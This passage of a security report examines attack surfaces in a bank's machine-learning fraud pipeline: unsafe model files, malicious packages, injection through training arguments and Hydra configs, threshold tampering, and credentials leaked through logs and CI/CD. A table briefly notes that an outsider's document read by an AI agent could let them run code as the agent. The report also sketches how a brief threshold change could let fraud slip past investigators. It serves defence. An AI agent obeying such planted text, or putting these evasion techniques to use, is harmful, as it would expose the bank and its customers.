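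The developers fixed all six, but others have found further gaps in Keras. In version 3.13.0, one kind of layer loaded external model files even in safe mode, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026). In version 3.14.0, some functions skipped the check for custom code if the programmer left the safe-mode setting blank, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481*.

A JSON model file can be unsafe to load even though it contains only data. Keras and skops use that data to decide which Python objects to build, so their safety depends on how well they check every name in the file. XGBoost's JSON carries much less risk because it describes trees that a fixed program evaluates.

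Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. When they saw a line of Keras code with safe mode off, 44 worried that it might run malicious code. With safe mode on, only eight did, and average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Some increase in comfort was justified, since safe mode blocks the simplest attack. But four of those eight were among the nine security specialists, so only four of the other 44 people still saw a risk. The survey was small and recruited partly through social media, so it can't show how common this confidence is among bank staff.

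### Vulnerability or documented feature?

Python's pickle format depends on being able to run code, so no update will remove that ability. Python's developers document it and warn users to load only data they trust, so it isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense.

Running code when a model file is loaded becomes a vulnerability when software promises to prevent it or hides it from the user. OSV's *CVE-2025-54886* (2025) lists skops's switch to joblib as a high-severity flaw, even though joblib worked as documented, because users had reason to think that skops's checks still applied. In February 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer reported that Flair, a language-processing library, similarly loaded model files with PyTorch's restrictions turned off. That report is summarised alongside HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025).

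Google's security team declined to fix the HDF5 problem in Keras and told Digregorio and colleagues that it didn't consider safe mode a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code," it wrote. The Keras team took the opposite view and fixed the problem, and OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) records it as a vulnerability. The security team's position is the safer one for a bank to plan around, given how many flaws have been found since.

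Banks commonly check their software against lists of known vulnerabilities. Such a check would find an outdated version of Keras but not a script that loads pickle files, because the lists don't count loading a pickle file as a vulnerability. To find such scripts, the bank has to search its own code for the commands that load these files.

A bank also has to check how its scripts use the safer formats. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) reported that the official tutorials for skops approved every unknown type in a file, which let malicious code run. Skops has since removed the option to trust everything with a single setting, but a script can still fetch the list of unknown types and approve all of it. A fraud team might be tempted to do this because skops doesn't trust XGBoost's types by default and nobody is there to review them during an unattended scheduled run. A safer script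 contains a fixed list of the types the bank's model needs and stops if it finds any other.

### Code that runs when people load models from hubs

Some models on public hubs come with separate Python files, which the loading software downloads and runs if the user agrees to trust them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 46,000 such models across five hubs. Of these, 36,697 were on Hugging Face, the largest hub, where they made up 1.7% of its 2.1 million models. The true number may be lower, because the study counted any repository with certain file names, some of which are common in ordinary Python projects.

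One study looked for weaknesses and signs of malware in code that runs when people load models. One tool flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were a routine debugging statement. A search for malware signatures matched 7.0% of the repositories, but 83% of those matches were for a 3D graphics file format. The study shows that a lot of unreviewed code runs when people load models, but gives little evidence of how much of it is malicious. None of the five model hubs in the study ran the code in a full sandbox.

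Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate for model files in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. They loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face, recorded what each did to the computer, and found 23 malicious files, or about one in 3,400. This is a minimum because they manually checked only the files their own tool had flagged.

Warnings on a hub don't stop people from using a model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company had flagged as unsafe. Public code on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them, and 185 software packages contained such references. The researchers found no attempt to verify a model's origin in the recurring patterns of code around these references. Flagged models aren't necessarily malicious, though, and the scanners described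 below raise many false alarms.

### What if the bank downloads no models?

A bank that trains its own fraud model avoids most of the danger from public hubs. Most of the load-time code on Hugging Face belongs to text-generation models, and an XGBoost model needs none. A bank that tried a tabular foundation model would be more exposed, because it would normally download the pretrained model from someone else. But a bank that never downloads a pretrained model still loads files and software from several sources.

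The internal model registry matters most. If the scoring service loads pickle files, anyone who can write to the registry can run code with the scoring service's permissions. That includes data scientists, whom the bank may have meant only to let save models, and any intruder who takes over the training job. Siddiq and colleagues didn't study private registries, so their figures don't measure how often banks have this weakness.

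Malicious code can also spread between colleagues who use *shared notebooks*, interactive documents for writing and running code. One person saves a half-finished model or a prepared table as a pickle file, and another opens it from a shared folder. Any code hidden in the file then runs with the second person's access, which may include the whole feature store. Files shared this way often bypass the registry and any checks there.

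Vendor models come from outside the bank, even if the bank classifies them as purchased software. The bank can ask for ONNX or XGBoost JSON files instead of pickle. If the vendor refuses, the bank can run the model in a separate service that receives only the features the model needs and returns a score.

*Package dependencies* are the hardest source of malicious code to avoid. Training and scoring programs use Python packages written by outsiders, and those packages depend on other packages. A malicious package can run code even when no model file is loaded.

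### Two compromised packages

In October 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use language models from many companies. The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, and in Docker images, which bundle software with everything it needs to run. It stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI services, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that it also installed a backdoor, a hidden way back into the computer. The credential stealer and the backdoor both ran every time Python started.

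A month later, the same thing happened to `agent-framework`, Microsoft's official package for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that attackers published two malicious versions 33 minutes apart. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) describes how the attackers stole secrets from automated build systems and obtained access tokens for GitHub and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

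Neither package scores payments, but a fraud team might install one to summarise cases for its investigators. The theft could happen without any program using the package. If the training job used the same Python installation, the malicious code would have started with the job and could have read its credentials, even if the team saved the fraud model as JSON.

A bank can reduce the risk from malicious package releases by installing only exact versions it has already tested. Scikit-learn also recommends fixing versions, but to make a model behave the same in training and in live use. A job with fixed versions won't automatically install a malicious new release, whether attackers published it through a maintainer's account or a compromised build system. An engineer who updates the version list at the wrong moment could still let one in, so a bank has reason to wait before adopting new releases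 unless they fix an urgent flaw. Separate Python installations for the fraud model and for experiments would further limit the damage.

### Scanners, restricted loaders and isolation

Scanners search model files for known signs of an attack. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded demonstrations of their six vulnerabilities to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face combines the results of several scanners into one label for each file. It marked three of the files "unsafe" and two "safe", and gave the sixth no final label because one scanner never finished. The two "safe" files were in the skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face also marked two harmless Keras models as unsafe because they contained custom code.

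In a 2026 study, Digregorio and colleagues compared several defences on 334 model files. Their own tool, RE-MOAT, loads a model and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting a server. It then compares those requests with a short list of actions that the framework normally needs. Other tools scan the file or restrict what it can load.

| Tool | Method | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 275) | Malicious files missed (of 59) |
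|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches for known patterns | 35 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a few suspicious actions | 1 | 17 |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Loads only numerical data and simple types | 117 | 0 |
| Fickling | Allows only listed libraries | 117 | 0 |
| PickleBall | Builds a list of allowed operations for each library | 73 | 0 |
| RE-MOAT | Allows only expected actions | 0 | 0 |

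RE-MOAT's perfect result depends partly on how the researchers defined "malicious". They reclassified 21 files that an earlier study had labelled malicious, 18 of which did little more than print a message. Under the earlier labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files. The new definition is reasonable if the aim is to prevent damage to the computer. But a file that prints an unexpected message may be an attacker's test, and a bank would want to know about it.

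The high false-alarm rates of the restricted loaders matter less to a bank than to a hub, which has to accept models of every kind. The bank in this report's example loads one model a week from its own training job and knows which types the file should contain. If the loader blocks the file, the bank should investigate why.

RE-MOAT supports PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow, and the researchers estimate that an experienced analyst would need one or two working days to add another framework. It has no defence against code that detects the test environment and waits to run until the model is in live use. Some attacks on TensorFlow run only when the model makes a prediction, so a test that merely loads the file would miss them.

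Isolation can limit the damage from code that gets past these checks. The bank can run the scoring service without internet access, with only the credentials it needs and no permission to change other files. Malicious code would then have trouble sending out customers' data or reaching the training job. But isolation can't stop the code from changing scores. If the code gave every transfer to the thief's account a score of 0.10, the bank would release the money. To prevent that, the bank needs a file format that can't carry code and a check, such as a digital signature, that the file is the one its training job produced.

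## Training commands as an attack surface

A digital signature can confirm that a model file came from the bank's own training job, but not that the job used the right data and settings, which depend on the command that started the job. Anyone who can change one argument of that command can change the next model, and some tools also let them run other programs on the training machine.

### What each argument controls

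A fuller version of the illustrative bank's weekly training command has six arguments:

```
bankml train --data transfers-2026 --labels-until 2026-10-31
  --features weekly --fraud-weight 100
  --save-as candidate-47 --validate on
```

| Argument | What it sets | What someone else could do by choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Data location (`--data`) | The transfers and labels to read | Train on a table they prepared, or on one that lacks investigators' verdicts |
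| Label cut-off date (`--labels-until`) | The last day of transfers to use | Include recent frauds that nobody has reported yet |
| Feature configuration (`--features`) | The list of features to compute | Leave out the features that expose a fraud, or in some tools choose code to run |
| Class weight (`--fraud-weight`) | How many legitimate transfers one fraud counts for | Push the scores of frauds below the threshold |
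| Output location (`--save-as`) | Where to save the model | Overwrite another model or some other file |
| Validation switch (`--validate`) | Whether to test the model before saving it | Let a bad model through |

The class weight shows how much one number can do. Take a group of 1,000 similar transfers, 50 of them frauds. If the model scores the group by its weighted share of frauds, a weight of w gives a score of 50w / (50w + 950). With a weight of 100, the score is 0.84, and the bank stops these transfers. With a weight of 1, the score is 0.05, and the bank accepts them all. (The poisoning example with 85 frauds in 100 transfers used a weight of 1.)

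File locations need particular care. MLflow is an open-source tool that records training runs, stores models and puts them into service. According to *CVE-2026-2033 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, MLflow's tracking server didn't properly check user-supplied file paths, which let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. Some training commands also accept the location of a partly trained model to resume from. Girnus (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-23298* that loading such a file in NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec library could run code hidden in it, as with other unsafe model files.

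An argument to a training command can cause harm in five ways. The table's class names come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of typical software defects.

| What happens to the text | Defect class | Standard repair |
|---|---|---|
| A program evaluates it as code | Code injection (CWE-94) | Use a parser that accepts only data |
| A program inserts it into a shell command | OS command injection (CWE-78) | Start the other program directly, with separate arguments |
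| A tool reads it as an extra option | Argument injection (CWE-88) | Mark where the options end, and restrict the allowed values |
| A tool uses it to select a function | Unsafe reflection (CWE-470) | Select from a fixed list |
| The tool correctly does something harmful | None, since the software works as designed | Check the value against the bank's own rules |

The first three rows are forms of *injection*, in which a program treats input that was meant to be data as code, a shell command or an extra option.

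### Text evaluated as code

The machine-learning framework TensorFlow includes a command-line tool, `saved_model_cli`, that can run a saved model on inputs the user types. Its `--input_examples` option takes a list of plain records. In 2021 Omer Kaspi of the security company JFrog found that the tool passed this text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. JFrog's *TensorFlow Python Code Injection* points out that users had no reason to expect this, because the option was supposed to accept only data and the documentation didn't mention the danger.

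The tool used `eval` because the same code handled another option, `--input_exprs`, which lets users write an input as a formula in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. Python's safer parser can't read such formulas.

In November 2021, TensorFlow's developers published a fix that made `--input_examples` read its text as JSON, which can't contain code. They also added a setting called `safe`, on by default, and a warning for users, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-41228 Detail*. But the tool could still call `eval` with the setting off, and it still passed formulas typed after `--input_exprs` to `eval`.

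Andey Robins of the University of Wyoming reported the remaining flaw, which became CVE-2022-29216 in May 2022. The developers had kept the unsafe route because several of their own tests used NumPy formulas, according to OSV's *GHSA-75c9-jrh4-79mc* (2022). They then removed it, so the tool parses all such text without `eval`. A bank that had installed TensorFlow 2.7.0 for the first fix still needed 2.7.2 or another corrected version to fix the second flaw.

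The final repair follows MITRE's standard advice to rewrite code so that it doesn't need `eval`. A switch that turns `eval` off is weaker because some part of the program may turn it back on.

The same mistake appeared more recently in the Python library for Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for training and deploying models. A function that searches SageMaker's catalogue of ready-made models passed the search text to `eval`, so anyone who controlled that text might have been able to run code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) replaced `eval` with a small parser in version 3.4.0, released in January 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-5r2p-pjr8-7fh7* (2026) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10, or "high", but repeats AWS's description of the advisory as "informational".

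### Why a flaw can be "not severe" and score 7.8

Both TensorFlow flaws prompted the same disagreement about severity. The maintainers considered the impact "not severe" because people always run the tool by hand. JFrog's *XRAY-189178* (2021) scored the first flaw 7.8 and advised users to remove the tool from their software images. MITRE's (2022) official record of the second flaw contains both the maintainers' judgement and a score of 7.8.

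These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The second flaw was scored on the assumption that the attacker has an ordinary account on the machine, needs no help from a victim and can gain full control over the data and the service. The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains the system, tells analysts to count only the powers that an attacker *gains*. One of its examples, scored 7.8, is a flaw that reveals the administrator's password to an ordinary user.

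The maintainers were right that an engineer who types a command into their own terminal gains nothing from such a flaw, because they could run the same code without the tool. But if someone can supply only the text of an argument, and the tool runs with another person's or program's permissions, that text crosses a trust boundary and the flaw gives its author those permissions.

| Who supplies the argument | Whose permissions the tool has | What the flaw adds |
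|---|---|---|
| An engineer at a terminal | The engineer's | Nothing |
| An analyst filling in a web form | The web service's | The analyst can run code as the web service |
| Anyone who can edit the scheduler's settings file | The scheduler's | The editor can run code as the scheduler |
| The writer of a document that an AI agent reads and copies from | The agent's | An outsider may be able to run code as the agent |

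The illustrative bank's scheduler runs `bankml train` unattended every Sunday night. If its settings file is in a folder that all data scientists can edit, a flaw like TensorFlow's would give each of them the scheduler's permissions. A web form for starting training runs would create the same problem with everyone allowed to use it, even if the form had only a date field, because a user could type something other than a date.

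FIRST tells analysts to score a shared software library for its worst reasonable use, then recalculate the score for each product built on it. If the bank scored its web form as a product that any logged-in employee could attack over the network, the score would be 8.8 instead of 7.8. The score would be 0 for a product that never used the faulty function. FIRST also warns against treating the published score as a measure of risk, because it doesn't account for how a particular organisation uses the software.

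The maintainers' statement was reasonable for a tool that people run by hand, but the maintainers can't control how others use it. A bank that reads "not severe" in an advisory should check which of its scripts, forms and agents call the tool, and who can influence the arguments.

### Text passed to a shell

A *shell* is a program that interprets typed commands. It treats some characters as instructions, such as "run this other command first and insert the result". If software builds a command by joining pieces of text and passes it to a shell, the shell will carry out any such instruction hidden in one of the pieces.

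MLflow had a command injection flaw in a model-serving feature, which inserted the model's address directly into a shell command, according to MITRE's *Command Injection in mlflow/mlflow* (2026). MITRE describes the main danger as a high-privilege service that serves models from a folder where lower-privilege users can write. Fraud teams usually work this way, letting many people save candidate models but only the scoring service handle live payments. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting mlflow package* (2026) lists only versions before 3.9.0rc0 as affected, although MITRE's record names no fixed version.

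The severity score again depends on who is assumed to supply the text. The official record rates the flaw 9.6, assuming an attacker on the same network with no account. *CVE-2026-0596* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 7.8, the score the formula gives for an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine.

In another MLflow flaw, the dangerous text came from a file stored with the model rather than from a typed argument. MLflow saves a list of the software packages that a model needs, and the serving machine installs them before loading the model. With one deployment setting, version 3.8.0 copied this list into a shell command without checking it, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-15379 Detail* (2026). A bank that saved its XGBoost model as JSON could still run an attacker's command from the package list. MLflow's developers fixed this in version 3.8.2.

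The standard fix is to start the program directly, without a shell, and pass each argument as a separate item in a list. Special characters then have no special effect because no shell interprets them. MITRE's *CWE-88* rates this approach as highly effective and warns against relying on a list of forbidden characters, which is likely to miss at least one.

### Text read as an extra option

Avoiding the shell doesn't solve every problem, because the tool also interprets its arguments. Most command-line tools treat text that begins with a dash as an option. If someone enters such text as the name of a new model in a web form, `bankml` might parse it as an option to skip validation or use different data.

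MITRE illustrates the problem with a short program that lists a file. The program accepts only letters, digits, underscores and dashes in the file name, which excludes every character with a special meaning to the shell. But a name that begins with a dash passes the check, and the listing tool treats it as options and lists a whole directory tree. MITRE also cites real cases, including a Python package manager that was protected against shell injection but still let users add options, potentially allowing them to run code.

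Many tools treat everything after a marker, usually two dashes on their own, as plain values. Where a tool lacks such a marker, the calling program can require names to begin with a letter or a digit. The bank can be stricter with most training arguments. It can convert a cut-off date into a real date and a class weight into a number, then check that each lies within a sensible range. It can also limit feature configurations to a list of approved names. The program that runs the command has to make these checks, because someone can bypass a check in the web page by sending the request directly.

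### Configuration that selects a function

Training programs often have too many settings to type out, so engineers keep them in configuration files. Hydra, an open-source library maintained by Meta, builds a program's settings from such files and lets users override individual values on the command line. Its `instantiate` function reads the name of a Python object from the configuration and creates that object, so an engineer can switch model types by changing a single word.

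`instantiate` accepts the name of any Python function, including functions that run code or start programs. Someone who controls the configuration can therefore choose both the function and its arguments. This doesn't require a parser bug, and it works even if the configuration file contains only ordinary text.

In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported this weakness in three libraries:

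- *NeMo* is NVIDIA's framework for building AI models. It passed a model's settings to Hydra without checking them, apparently since at least 2020. More than 700 models on the Hugging Face hub use its format.
- *Uni2TS* is Salesforce's library for forecasting from time series, such as daily sales. Its models store their numerical parameters in safetensors, a format designed not to contain code, but the library read a separate settings file and passed part of it to Hydra.
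- *FlexTok* is an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. It also used safetensors and passed settings to Hydra.

Each library used Hydra only to create its own components, and the developers had apparently overlooked that it would run other functions too. Unit 42 told the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries had fixes by the time it published its findings. As of December 2025, it had found no malicious model files that exploited the weakness. None of these libraries is designed for fraud detection, but the weakness may be common. Unit 42 found more than a hundred Python libraries in use with Hugging Face models, and almost 50 of them used Hydra, though not necessarily unsafely.

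The weakness in Hydra itself received a CVE record in August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026) lists untrusted configuration, command-line overrides and model metadata as possible sources of the dangerous text. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) adds that Hydra isn't a network service, so an attacker needs an application or workflow that passes untrusted text to `instantiate`. As with TensorFlow's tool, the danger depends on who can control the argument.

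The record lists version 1.3.4 as fixed, but the fix, a block list of dangerous functions, offers only partial protection. Unit 42 had examined an unreleased block list in January and found it trivial to evade, because Python can reach the same function under several names and the list compared only the exact name. Hydra's documentation page *Execution whitelist* warns that users of version 1.3 must still trust their configuration and must not treat the block list as a security boundary. A bank whose scanner reports that Hydra is up to date could easily miss this limitation.

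Version 1.4 introduces a stronger fix, an allow list of the functions that a configuration may select. It was still a release candidate in November 2026, according to the upgrade notes, also titled *Execution whitelist*. Version 1.5 will require either an allow list or an explicit decision to turn the checks off. The allow list has to be in the program's own code, since anyone who could edit both the configuration and the list could approve their own choice. The functions on it also need to be narrow. If the list includes a function that can start any program, an attacker can still use its arguments to choose which program runs.

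NVIDIA's fix for NeMo shows how thorough a check may need to be. The library first compares each name in the configuration, including deeply nested ones, with a list of approved packages. It then loads the named object and checks where it comes from, because a name that begins with an approved package can refer to an object outside that package.

A fraud team can often avoid looking up functions by name. Aggregated features like those of Paladini and colleagues need only four operations, such as count and sum. A training program can use a table to match each operation's name to one function and reject any other name. GCVE's *CWE-470*, a public copy of MITRE's entry for this defect, calls this approach "indirect selection".

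### Jobs that run stored functions

Some training services accept a function in place of a setting. With SageMaker's library, an engineer can mark a Python function to run in the cloud. The library saves the function as a file in Amazon's S3 storage, and a cloud machine loads and runs it. Anyone who could replace that file could run their own code with the job's permissions.

To prevent this, the library protected each file with an HMAC, a short code computed from the file's contents and a secret key. The cloud machine recomputed the code and rejected any file that didn't match. This works only while the key stays secret, because anyone who has the key used to verify files can also compute a valid code for a fake one.

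The library disclosed the key in several places. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026) reports that the description of a training job included it. Someone who could read that description and write to the job's output location might be able to plant files that would run with the next job. AWS later found the same kind of exposure in the descriptions of deployed models (AWS, *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597*, 2026) and then in pipeline definitions. AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (September 2026) reports that the pipeline exposure let one user run code in another user's pipeline within the same company account.

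Someone who could view a job's description and write to shared storage could run code as a colleague. Data scientists often need that write access, and a company may let many people view job descriptions because doing so looks harmless.

For pipelines, version 3.11.0 of the library replaced the shared secret with a pair of keys. The private key stays on the engineer's computer and signs files, which the public key can only verify. Installing the new version doesn't remove a secret already stored in a pipeline's definition, so the team also has to update each existing pipeline. AWS advises teams that can't upgrade immediately to restrict who can read pipeline definitions and to give each user a separate storage location.

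### Harm from a valid option

An attacker who can edit the training command can use documented settings to turn off validation or lower the class weight, without exploiting a software flaw. Honest mistakes in these settings have the same effect. The label cut-off is probably the hardest setting to get right, because even a sensible-looking value can mislabel many frauds.

Suppose the bank fixes each transfer's label 30 days after the payment and labels it legitimate if nobody has reported it by then. Suppose also that 40% of frauds come to light only after 30 days. Both numbers are invented. If the bank relies entirely on customers' reports, the labels for one month are as follows:

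- Frauds labelled correctly: 2,000 × 0.60 = 1,200.
- Frauds labelled legitimate: 2,000 × 0.40 = 800.

The illustrative bank would normally lose fewer labels than this, because its detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 frauds and investigators label those within days. Only the other 200 depend on customers' complaints, so a 30-day cut-off would mislabel 40% of them, or 80 frauds. If someone pointed `--data` at a table that contained customers' complaints but not investigators' verdicts, the number would rise to 800. Checking each argument separately would not catch this, because the table would be real and the cut-off would be the usual one. MITRE recommends checking data again after a program combines several sources, for this kind of reason.

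The effect on the model can be large. The earlier group of 1,000 transfers with 50 frauds scores 0.84 with a class weight of 100. If 40% of its frauds carry the wrong label, only 30 are labeled as fraud in the training data, and the score falls to 3,000 / (3,000 + 970), or 0.76. The bank would then start accepting these payments, because the score is below the threshold of 0.80. If only 4% of the labels were wrong, as with the 80 frauds, the score would be 0.83 and the bank would still stop them.

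This calculation assumes that late reports are spread evenly across all kinds of fraud. But scams that trick customers into paying may come to light later than account takeovers, so a short cut-off would harm scam detection most. An insider who wanted such scams to go through could move the cut-off date closer to the training run, giving victims even less time to report them, and the command would still contain an ordinary date.

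The validation step may not reveal the problem, because it normally uses the same labels. For example, a detector that flags 90% of all frauds, whether customers report them early or late, would flag 1,800 frauds, but only 1,080 of them would carry the label "fraud". Its measured recall would be 1,080 out of 1,200, which is still 90%. Its measured precision would fall from 27% to 16%, because the other 720 frauds would count as false alarms. An engineer who saw only the lower precision might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, which would let through more fraud.

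The standard fix is to build the bank's rules into the training program. The program can calculate the cut-off from the date of the run instead of accepting any date, and reject any wait shorter than the bank's approved minimum. It can also count the fraud labels before training and stop if the number has dropped sharply. A fall from about 2,000 a month to 1,200 would be easy to notice, but a fall of 80 could be normal variation.

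Changing the cut-off cannot remove the problem entirely. Waiting 90 days would give customers more time to report frauds, but the newest labelled payments would be three months old. The bank can reduce this trade-off by correcting old labels whenever a late report arrives and using the corrected labels in the next weekly run.

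## Deployment commands and their credentials as an attack surface

Changing a deployment command affects payments sooner than changing a training command, because the change takes effect with the next payment rather than the next model. Any person or program with a valid credential can run deployment commands.

### What the commands change

Five kinds of deployment command matter most for a fraud detector.

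| Command | Normal use | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Promote a model | Put this week's approved model into live use | Put a weak or untested model into live use |
| Set the threshold | Match the number of alerts to the number of investigators | Let most frauds through, or swamp the investigators |
| Split traffic | Try a new model on a small share of transfers | Send some transfers to a model that accepts everything |
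| Change the feature source | Move to a new version of the feature store | Score payments using old or false histories |
| Roll back | Restore the previous model after a fault | Restore a model whose weaknesses the attacker already knows |

Some of these changes would be hard to notice. If an attacker sent 10% of transfers to a model that accepted everything, recall would fall from 90% to 81%, which could pass for the effect of an ordinary change in fraudsters' habits. If an attacker switched the detector to a copy of the feature store that had stopped updating a week earlier, the 30-day sum for a thief's new account would stay at zero however many payments it received.

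An intruder who can roll the deployed model back to an old version can make an outdated stolen copy of that version match the deployed model again. The old version would pass a signature check because the bank's own training job produced it.

Cloud tools make it easy to change a live service. In one example published by AWS, a single call changes a service's configuration values, which could easily include a team's fraud-score threshold. Another AWS example deletes a label called `LIVE`, which other programs use to find the current version of a service, and the command prints nothing. Neither example involves a fraud model, but a fraud-scoring service can run on the same platform.

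### A raised threshold compared with poisoning

Suppose an intruder can run `bankml deploy` and wants more fraudulent transactions to get through. The first row of the table shows the illustrative bank's normal month, and the other rows use invented figures for higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Frauds flagged (of 2,000) | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,800 | 4,990 | 90% | 27% |
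| 0.90 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 900 | 900 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 50 | 10% | 80% |

Raising the detector's threshold to 0.95 increases the number of frauds it misses from 200 to 1,100 a month. This requires changing only one argument in the deployment command, and it works immediately. Planting a backdoor in 1% of a month's records would require altering 10,000 rows and waiting for the next retraining, and it would work only for payments that carried the trigger.

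The model file doesn't change, so its digital signature stays valid. PR-AUC doesn't change either, because it measures the model's ranking across all thresholds. Precision rises from 27% to 50%. An engineer who watched only PR-AUC and precision would conclude that the detector had improved.

The main drawback for the intruder is that investigators would notice a lasting change. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cuts alerts from 6,790 a month to 1,800. A short change is much harder to see. In ten minutes the bank scores about 230 transfers and flags one or two of them. If alerts arrive at random and at a steady rate, about one ten-minute period in five has none even at the normal threshold. An intruder could raise the threshold, let an accomplice's payments through and restore it before anyone missed an alert, though the fixed rules might still stop some of those payments. The bank's best evidence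 would be its record of the two threshold changes, so it should investigate any unexplained change, however brief.

### The life of a credential

Suppose an engineer creates a key for the script that deploys each week's model. She sets no expiry date so that an expired key won't make the scheduled run fail, and she lets the key deploy to every service because working out the exact permissions would take longer.

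Engineers often supply the script's key in an *environment variable*, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Any program that the script starts normally inherits a copy, even if it has no use for the key. The alternative is to store the key in a file, which other programs running under the same account can usually read. According to AWS, its command-line tool uses a key in an environment variable instead of the one in the user's saved profile. A forgotten variable can therefore make a command run under the wrong identity.

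The script then passes the key to a command. If the key is an argument, it appears in the machine's list of running processes, which other users can often read. When a person types the command, the shell usually saves the whole line in a history file. AWS's *Data protection in the Amazon CLI* describes an optional feature in version 1 of the tool that also saves the data each command sends and receives.

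Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes malware that copied environment variables from running processes. On companies' own build machines, it also searched more than 50 locations, including command histories, for secrets.

Finally, the command may print the key in its output. An automated system saves that output in a log, where the key may remain long after the command has finished. Anyone who can read the log can reuse the key until someone revokes it.

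### Secrets in build logs

In 2023, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks followed up a user's complaint about Azure's command-line tool, which manages services on Microsoft's cloud. Many of the tool's commands printed the full settings of the service they had just changed, including passwords and keys stored in environment variables. The company's *All the Small Things* (2023) describes how a simple search of public code soon led to sensitive values in the logs of one of Microsoft's projects.

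The tool was working as its developers intended. An engineer who runs it at a terminal already knows the information it prints, but in an automated system, everyone who can read the log sees that information too. Even in a private project, an attacker might need only one stolen account with read-only access to obtain live passwords.

Masking known secrets in logs doesn't fully prevent leaks. GitHub, the code-hosting service, masks any value that a script has declared secret. Palo Alto Networks found teams that created a service with one script and deleted it with another. The first script declared the password, so GitHub masked it. The second didn't need the password and never declared it, so GitHub didn't mask it when the Azure tool printed it. A bank could make the same mistake with a script that only changes a fraud-detection threshold.

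The problem is recorded as CVE-2023-36052, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10. Microsoft (2023) stopped one group of commands from printing secrets in version 2.53.1 and advised customers to install version 2.54. It also extended the masking of secrets in its build systems, but said that the masking didn't cover every kind of secret.

In 2024, Orca Security reported the same behaviour in the command-line tools for AWS and Google Cloud. Its researchers searched public code for the AWS commands and got more than 1,000 results. They checked some by hand and found dozens of projects leaking potentially sensitive information. Both companies said the behaviour was expected. AWS expanded its documentation, and Google pointed to an option that suppresses the output.

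Since version 2.61, Azure's tool has also displayed a warning by default when it detects a secret in its output, according to Microsoft. The company's developers say the detection covers almost all commands. But the warning doesn't remove the secret from the log. It can also halt a script that treats any message on the error channel as a failure, which gives teams a reason to turn the warning off.

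According to AWS, its PowerShell tools mask sensitive data on the screen by default, but AWS's *Controlling command output in the Amazon CLI* warns that the main command-line tool's output may include environment variables and tells users to suppress what they don't need. A bank that uses the command-line tool can avoid most of the problem by keeping passwords in a dedicated secrets store, so that the service's settings contain only a reference to them.

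### How build and release systems concentrate access

Most software teams use an automated system for continuous integration and continuous deployment (CI/CD). When an engineer changes the code, the system downloads the tools it needs, tests the change, then builds and deploys the software. At a bank, it might also run a deployment command such as `bankml deploy`. It therefore needs credentials for the code, the model registry and the live service, and it runs tools written by outsiders on the same machines that use those credentials.

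In March 2025, attackers compromised one such tool, tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a code change has altered. More than 23,000 projects used it, according to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025). The attackers stole a credential that let them change the tool's code, then redirected its existing version labels to a malicious copy. Projects that referred to the tool by one of those labels ran the new code without changing anything themselves. The malicious code printed the secrets in the build machine's memory to the log, which anyone could read if the project was public. The exposed secrets included access keys and private encryption keys, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025).

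The attackers had first gained access in November 2024 through a different project, SpotBugs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise*. They moved from project to project by stealing credentials. Their first known target was an open-source project run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where they obtained write access to the code. A maintainer removed the vulnerable script about an hour and a half later, and Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack did no damage.

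The harm was much smaller than the number of projects using the tool would suggest. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Endor Labs found only 218 projects that leaked secrets. Most of those secrets were short-lived tokens that expired when the job finished, but the engineer's key had no expiry date and would have remained useful.

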